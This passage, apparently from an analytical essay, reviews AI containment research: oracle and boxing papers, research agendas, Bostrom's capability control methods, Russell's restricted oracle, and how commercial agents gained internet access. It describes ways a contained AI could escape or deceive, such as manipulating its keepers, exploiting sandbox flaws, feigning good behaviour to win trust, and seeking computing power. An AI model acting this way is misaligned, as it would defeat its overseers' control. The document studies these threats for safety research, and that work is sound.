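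The other participant then narrowed the claim to people who had made useful advances in oracle safety, counting Armstrong but not Yampolskiy. The participant said that all of them wanted a safe oracle so they could quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could stop them, and that they had not written this in academic articles because it would sound like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe". The participant admitted that the claim was hard to evaluate and asked for counterexamples. Sotala did not look for counterexamples and conceded that the other person was better placed to know what researchers privately thought.

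Sotala's claim is mostly right, since none of the four papers sets out a plan to use an oracle during a short lead over rivals. But "only feasibility" is too strong. Chalmers discussed why people would want to give a contained AI more access, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy rejected some measures because competing projects would find them too burdensome. They also saw the container as a temporary tool. That is a kind of strategy, but it doesn't address a rival who doesn't use one.

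The evidence for the claim about private aims is much thinner. It is one person's testimony about other people's beliefs, with no named witness or document. The claim is also hard to refute, because anyone who turned out to think otherwise might not count as having made a "useful contribution". *Racing to the Precipice* shows that Armstrong and Bostrom understood the danger of competition by 2013 and said so publicly. But the paper recommends trust and joint projects rather than a decisive lead, so it doesn't support the claim that they saw such a lead as the answer.

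The idea also appeared in a physics journal, where Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey reports Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that the first team with an oracle that worked like a calculator could become powerful enough to prevent the creation of other AGIs. In the same LessWrong discussion, another commenter pointed out that a MIRI fundraising appeal had described using the first advanced AI to develop technologies that would bring the world to a safer period. These sources show that some people connected with the field had the plan in mind, but not that every useful contributor to oracle research did.

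A short lead would answer the strategic objection only if the team could use it. To stop rivals within six months, the team would probably need long, detailed answers about technology or politics, and would have to act on them before it could check them thoroughly. Yes/no answers to safe questions would help little. The plan would therefore give the team a reason to relax the container's tightest limits, especially if it believed a rival was close behind. Sotala had made a related point in his first comment, that trying to be first means joining a race, which leaves less time to make the AI safe.

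### Internet access and personal agents

Commercial developers quickly gave their AI systems access to the outside world. ChatGPT could not consult the internet at its release in November 2022. Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot with web search in February 2023, and OpenAI gave some ChatGPT users web browsing the next month. Bengio observed that the language models of the time had little or no agency, but that Auto-GPT, a program that lets a model pursue goals step by step, had shown how people could turn them into goal-driven systems. By late 2026, personal agents were an ordinary consumer product. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects. In December, OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month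 to those paying $20. Forlini reports that computing costs had prevented a wider release, and that Dots compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that both Dots and Muse can also access users' logins and calendars.

This is good evidence that usefulness and competition lead owners to open the box, at least for systems they consider safe enough to sell, but it does not show that they ignore danger. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots less than a day after it delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Each agent works on its own cloud computer, which limits what it can reach directly, but a user who connects an email account authorises a route out. The millions of people who decide what to connect are in effect gatekeepers, and they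 connect their accounts because the agent is of little use otherwise.

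## How much of the field's effort went into containment

An AI agent with its owner's email password is much less contained than a machine in a sealed room. Whether such agents disrupt AI safety researchers' plans depends on how much those plans relied on containment. The researchers could have worked on containment without expecting it to succeed, or urged developers to use it without expecting them to listen.

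### Study, recommendation, reliance and forecast

Researchers who study containment may be trying to show that it fails. Those who recommend it advise developers to use it, usually as one safeguard among several. Those who rely on it treat it as the main safeguard, so their whole plan fails if the container does. Someone who thinks boxes are useless can still forecast that developers will box their systems.

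People can work on a safety measure, or insist on it, without treating it as enough to make something safe. An engineer may spend years testing lifeboats and an inspector may insist on them, but neither would send a leaking ship to sea because it carried enough of them. Whether shipowners will pay for lifeboats is a separate question.

Papers, grants and working hours show that people studied containment. Showing that they recommended it requires advice addressed to somebody who builds AI. Showing that they relied on it requires a plan to use an AI with unknown or hostile goals while only the container prevents a disaster, or an argument that good containers make work on an AI's motives unnecessary. Showing that they made a forecast requires a statement about what developers will do, preferably with a date.

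All the main containment papers count as study. The table also includes Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey because it gives advice on containment and predicts how developers will behave.

| Work | Advice to developers | Part played by the container | Expectation about developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy (2012) | Follow the confinement protocol and never release the AI | It might delay harm | Assumes willing keepers |
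| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) | Always use physical barriers | Necessary but not sufficient | Assumes willing keepers |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) | Use boxing as a first line of defence | Too risky to depend on alone | Owners will give oracles more freedom |
| Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) | Test any untrusted AGI in a container | Makes testing safer and its results trustworthy | Competing projects will reject burdensome measures |
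| Babcock and colleagues (2017) | Combine several dissimilar layers | A tool for developing AGIs that won't need it | Responsible developers will accept modest costs but not heavy ones |

A researcher can assume that an AI's keepers will be willing to contain it without predicting that any will be. Someone writing a manual for a safe likewise assumes that the reader wants to lock it, without estimating how many people leave theirs open.

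The two papers on testing come closest to relying on containment, but only while developers test an AGI whose goals they don't know. The container is the developers' main protection until they have a design they can trust. Even for that period, Babcock and colleagues did not think existing tools were good enough. They searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical flaw reported within the past two years. New flaws were appearing often enough to suggest that many more remained. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy for a human to spot, but saw no reason to expect that any of these products would ever hold a smarter-than-human intelligence.

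Their main reason for starting work while AGI might still be decades away was that a container would need years of review by independent experts. They wanted a design that people could eventually trust after such a review, even if it needed a few simple repairs along the way. This argument supports more study and implies that nobody should yet have relied on the result.

### People, money and venues

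Six people wrote the four main papers, and Yampolskiy was an author of three of them. The total rises to 13 with O'Rourke, who worked with Armstrong on rewards for oracles, and the six researchers who wrote the 2016 impossibility proof. Several of them did much of their work on other approaches. Armstrong, for example, moved from studying how to confine an AI to studying its incentives.

None of the four main papers appeared at a computer security venue. Security researchers were best equipped to build a container, and Yampolskiy had hoped they would take up the problem.

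In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues thanked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Effective Altruism Ventures, a charitable funder, for helping to fund the project. Yampolskiy separately thanked Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, for funding part of his work. The acknowledgements give no amounts, so they can't show what share of the field's money went to containment.

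They do show that containment had reached some of the main funders of AI safety, but those funders were backing many approaches at once and not relying on any single one. Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom, whose work covered far more than containment.

MIRI's 2016 colloquium in Berkeley is similar evidence. It included Babcock's talk on containers and Armstrong's "box of tricks", which listed flaws in the boxed oracle alongside eight other ideas. Hosting the talks showed that MIRI was interested in containment, but not that it was confident in it. Babcock's slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* end with jobs that programmers could start immediately, such as automating the setup of boxes from existing software, strengthening the code libraries common in machine learning, and building debuggers that a contained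 program could not attack. A field that had put much effort into containers would probably have done some of these basic jobs already.

In their containment guidelines, Babcock and colleagues saw encouraging progress on the human side, where Yampolskiy had proposed ways to limit what an AGI can say to its operators. On stopping an AGI from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet, they wrote that "essentially no work has been done on this problem". Researchers who want support for a subject have a reason to call it neglected, but these three were among the few people working on it and would have known about any sizeable rival project.

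### The place of containment in research agendas

In August 2014, MIRI published an agenda listing nine directions it thought others should pursue in AGI safety research. Five concerned tools for verifying that a complex system does what its designers specified. The other four concerned what the specification should be, and one of those was to work out desirable checks on an AGI's behaviour, such as restricting its output, as in an oracle, or installing tripwires.

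Containment therefore took up part of one item in nine. In that item, MIRI warned that checks on an AGI are especially difficult because the AGI has to help enforce them. If it doesn't, it may use its problem-solving ability to look for loopholes, as in Yampolskiy's discussion of a boxed AI. The same article gives a reason to distrust sandbox tests, which is that people will want to use a general system in more and more settings, and it is hard to build a test that represents them all.

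MIRI's staff worked mainly on the mathematics of intelligent agents, such as how a program that rewrites itself could be sure of keeping its goals. MIRI chose this partly because it expected theory to improve its understanding of the whole problem, and partly because few others were doing it. Few people were working on containment either, so MIRI evidently expected more from theory.

FLI gave containment much more space. Around the start of 2015 it drafted *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a long list of topics for potential grant applicants. Containment and the detection of escapes fill about three of the 27 pages before the references (11%), and about a quarter of the 12 pages on long-term research. Long-term work on verification gets roughly one page. Babcock and Kramár were among those who contributed project ideas, a year before their first paper on containers,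 which may help explain the emphasis.

Much of this material goes beyond what the containment papers covered. The contributors wanted a container that AI builders would choose to use, so they suggested making it better than ordinary tools for inspecting a running program. Builders might adopt it just to make debugging software that runs on many machines less awkward. They also suggested that if containing AI in general proved too hard, developers could design one AI and its container together, basing the containment on the strengths and weaknesses of that AI's design.

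Under "psychological containment", the survey proposes repeating the AI-box experiment and documenting what each side tried, which Yudkowsky had kept secret in his own games. It also points to the controls that keep people from misusing nuclear weapons. A laboratory could screen and monitor its operators, stage false alarms to see how they decide under pressure, and require two people to approve critical decisions, whereas in the AI-box games a single gatekeeper decided whether to release the AI.

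For hardware, the contributors separated leaks that use known technology from leaks that use anything the laws of physics allow. Preventing the first kind is a large but ordinary security project. Preventing the second may have no end, because people would have to rule out inventions that nobody has made. The survey also raises the question of how to dispose safely of the hardware after shutting down a boxed AI, a practical matter that the main papers neglected.

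*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* also says extra safeguards would still be appropriate when studying or testing a possible superintelligence, even if researchers seemed to have solved the problems of its goals and of controlling it. But it argues against relying on those safeguards. An AI with alien goals could behave well inside its container to win trust, and could have disguised itself by the time anyone inspected it. Its developers would therefore need to see into its reasoning and catch the moment when it first thinks of deceiving them. The survey concludes that this kind of transparency is important, "perhaps even more so than containment per se".

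A third agenda, aimed at mainstream machine learning researchers, gave containment a smaller part. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, sets out five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers never intended), supervision when human feedback is expensive, safe exploration, and situations unlike the ones an AI was trained on. Containment is not one of the five, though sandboxes and tripwires appear as possible remedies for reward hacking. Babcock's imaginary Mario player, which breaks out of its game to raise its score, is an example of reward hacking.

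These documents differ too much for a single percentage to describe the field. Page counts are also a poor measure of effort, because an organisation can write three pages of questions in an afternoon, while a proof or a working program may take years. However, all the agendas include containment in some form, and none makes it the central topic.

### Capability control in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom took a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014), the most influential book of the period. He compared controlling an AI to the economist's principal-agent problem, in which one party hires another who has different interests and knows things the first does not. A house buyer, for example, can't tell how many houses their agent really visited. A project to build a superintelligence has this problem twice. Its sponsors have the familiar problem of making sure that the engineers do what they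 were hired to do, and the engineers have the unfamiliar problem of making sure that the AI does what they built it to do.

Bostrom divided the possible answers into capability control and motivation selection, also called motivational control. The legal scholar John Danaher summarised the chapter on capability control for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. The chapter covers four groups of methods: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

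Boxing may be physical or informational. Bostrom had few objections to physical barriers, but thought they might have subtle weaknesses and give people a false sense of security. Informational containment cuts the AI off from networks and limits what passes between it and people, at the extreme to typed questions and answers of "yes" or "no". The people typing the questions can still be manipulated, although such short answers would make that harder. Even together, the two kinds of barrier don't isolate the AI perfectly, because any contact with a person compromises the isolation.

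Incentive methods set up the AI's environment so that it gets more of what it values by cooperating. In the most precise version, the AI values only tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that people create in advance, store safely and hand over one at a time. Suppose the most satisfaction the AI can ever have is 100 units. The first token gives it 99 units, and each later token gives it 99% of what remains, so the second gives 0.99 units. The AI therefore always has far more to gain from the next token than from all later ones combined.

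Bostrom supposed that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token and that defecting carries at least a 2% risk. If losing a token ends the supply, an AI that cooperates can expect more than 98.01 units (99% of 99), while an AI that defects can expect at most 98 units (98% of 100), even if success would bring it unlimited tokens. Cooperating has the higher expected value, but the guaranteed margin is only 0.01 units. If the AI put the risk of defecting at 1.5%, defecting could be worth up to 98.5 units, and cooperating would no longer be guaranteed to be better.

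Bostrom's own doubts were about the people who hand out the tokens. The AI might distrust them, or worry that they would fall ill or lose power, and take precautions that endanger everybody else. People might also fail to notice that the AI's work was harming them, and keep rewarding it. A related idea, "anthropic capture", relies on the AI thinking it may be living in a simulation and behaving as it expects the simulators to reward. Nobody would have to build the simulation, but the AI would have to guess correctly what its makers want.

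Stunting means giving the AI slow hardware, little memory or limited data. The AI may overcome these limits if they are too weak, but limits that are too strict make it just another piece of unintelligent software. Limiting its data may also fail, because a superintelligence might infer a great deal from facts that look narrow, such as the chemistry of small proteins. Tripwires shut the project down if the AI tries to breach its container, if its abilities grow too fast, or if its internal processing changes in a suspicious way. Bostrom thought tripwires were useful during development, together with other methods, but that developers might lose patience if the alarms kept interrupting their work.

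Capability control takes up a small part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book of about 350 pages. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, places all the capability control methods on pages 129 to 138, and its entry on boxing gives pages 129 to 131. Bostrom returned to oracles in the following chapter, so the full total is higher. But two later chapters deal with how to give a machine values and how to choose them. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by researchers in Karlsruhe, gives the argument's conclusion as the need to control superintelligent systems through the design of their values. Capability control was meant to support that work, mainly while the AI was still under development.

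Some readers at the time saw capability control as a temporary measure. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for an online reading group that discussed the chapter in December 2014, compares it to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for something better but doesn't solve the problem. The organiser added that this view might be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could be nearly as useful as a free one that shared its owners' goals. The notes list the 2012 papers on oracles and confinement as further reading, with the remark "I have not necessarily read these".

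### Who thought a box would be enough

Few researchers relied on boxes, so their arguments against boxing may have been aimed at other people's proposals. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness* says that "every now and then" somebody proposes building a superintelligence that only answers questions, and it argues against the idea. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* similarly notes that people often propose physical isolation as a way to make even an unfriendly AGI harmless. It says long-term boxing is unlikely to work because the AGI could persuade somebody to free it, but that boxing "may add some degree of safety" while people develop a friendly AI. It also lists most of the methods from the 2012 papers.

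FLI's survey is more useful evidence because it reports a belief and not just a proposal. It describes the safety of oracles, and of AIs that act only in a virtual world, as "a common assumption", and says nobody had substantiated either claim. A self-improving oracle, for instance, might come to want knowledge for its own sake and slant its answers to get people to run experiments it wants to learn from. So by about 2015, people close to the field thought that too many others trusted oracles.

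None of these sources names the people who held the belief. Opponents of a view also tend to remember its simplest versions, so their accounts are poor evidence of how carefully anyone had thought about it. The reading group's notes do include a named example, from a review of *Superintelligence* by the science writer Brian Clegg. Clegg liked the book but thought Bostrom had merely assumed that nobody could contain such an AI, and had paid too little attention to ways of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Clegg trusted physical control more than Bostrom did, but he was a reviewer and did not work in the field.

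Confidence in containment may therefore have been greatest among newcomers and sceptics. That would explain why researchers discussed it so much but spent so little time working on it. They had to respond each time someone suggested it, and they could do so without building anything.

### Russell's plan for a short deadline

The best counter-example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* describes a workshop that Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI held in 2018. The organisers asked what people would do if they knew for certain that superintelligent AI would arrive within a decade. Russell said he would persuade developers to hold off on general-purpose agents, which choose their own actions in the real world, and to build an oracle instead. Meanwhile, researchers would work on making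 oracles provably safe, as far as possible.

Russell's first reason was that an oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, so developers might accept the restriction. His second was that an oracle would almost certainly be easier to control than an agent, which would improve the chance of solving the problem before the deadline. His oracle could read a stored copy of everything people have written but had no direct access to the internet. It could answer only with "yes", "no" or a probability.

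Russell, one of the best-known people in the field, recommended using a tightly restricted AI as the main plan in an emergency, and any account of the field's views should include this. He proposed persuading developers to choose an oracle because they could not be expected to do so unprompted, so his recommendation was not a forecast. It also depends on a hypothetical deadline. The rest of the book argues for a different long-term approach, in which machines are uncertain about what people want and learn it from them.

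Russell did not propose to rely on containment either. His book discusses boxing among the quick fixes that occur to people when they first hear about the risk, and lists serious difficulties with it. An oracle that aims to answer accurately and promptly has an incentive to break out and acquire more computing power, or to control its questioners so that they ask only easy questions. It would study its hardware and its questioners as carefully as people study their own universe. Nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure against ordinary human attackers.

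Russell's remedy was to restrict how the oracle reasons. Developers could require that it output only conclusions that its information justifies, and check mathematically that the program obeys this rule. A false answer about a reactor would then be impossible unless the information was misleading. *Human Compatible* acknowledges that some danger would remain. Some part of the system must still decide which calculations to run, and because that part aims to reach strong conclusions quickly, it has a reason to seek computing power and protect its existence.

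The rule also suits some of Russell's examples better than others. A provably sound reasoner could use evidence to give the probability that an infection causes Alzheimer's disease. But whether banning autonomous weapons is a good idea depends partly on what people value, so valid reasoning from facts alone will not settle it. To answer such questions, the oracle would need some account of human values, which is the hard problem developers had hoped to postpone.

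### What people later said the field had assumed

In April 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, published an essay in *Time* comparing the world's response to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore an approaching comet. *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI* quotes the essay's list of things that "conventional past wisdom" advised against doing with powerful AI, all of which people had done by then: teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet, giving it a public API (an interface that lets anyone's software use it) and starting an arms race.

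Tegmark made the same complaint in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that month. He recalled that many safety researchers had warned for years against teaching an AI to write code or giving it internet access. A forum post about the interview, *Summary*, gives Bing Chat and AutoGPT as examples of systems with internet access and reports the view that AI development was violating all the reasonable safety norms.

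Tegmark had contributed project ideas to FLI's survey, so he knew the earlier discussions. But his testimony is about advice. A list of things not to do shows what people recommended, and people usually warn against something only when they expect that someone might try it.

The written record best supports the item about the internet. Yampolskiy's protocol ruled out a connection, FLI's survey covers the problem of running an AI on many machines without accidentally connecting it to the internet, and Russell's oracle was to work from stored text. The containment literature gives less support to the other items. The survey includes tripwires for an AI that modifies its own software, which is a narrower concern than writing code in general. The closest match for public access is Babcock's warning that publishing an AGI's output is much riskier than showing it to developers. Armstrong, Bostrom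 and Shulman had modelled the danger of arms races in 2013. "Conventional wisdom" fairly describes the advice about the internet, but it makes the whole list sound more settled than these sources do.

There is limited support for the stronger claim that researchers *expected* developers to keep AI in a box. The 2017 guidelines were mainly about AGIs under test in a laboratory, where, as Babcock and colleagues noted, people could physically disconnect the machine. But this was the situation the guidelines were meant for, not a prediction that AI would be tested in isolation before anyone outside the laboratory could use it. The same guidelines predict that developers would refuse the more burdensome forms of isolation.

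Other statements from the period support the same conclusion. In 2014 Bostrom warned that some sponsors and developers might not accept the loss of usefulness from physical containment, and MIRI wrote that the users of an AGI would have incentives to use it in more and more environments. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected competition to turn oracles into agents. In 2016, almost seven years before Tegmark's essay, Babcock wrote in his slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* that the audience should expect every AGI experiment to run on network-connected computers.
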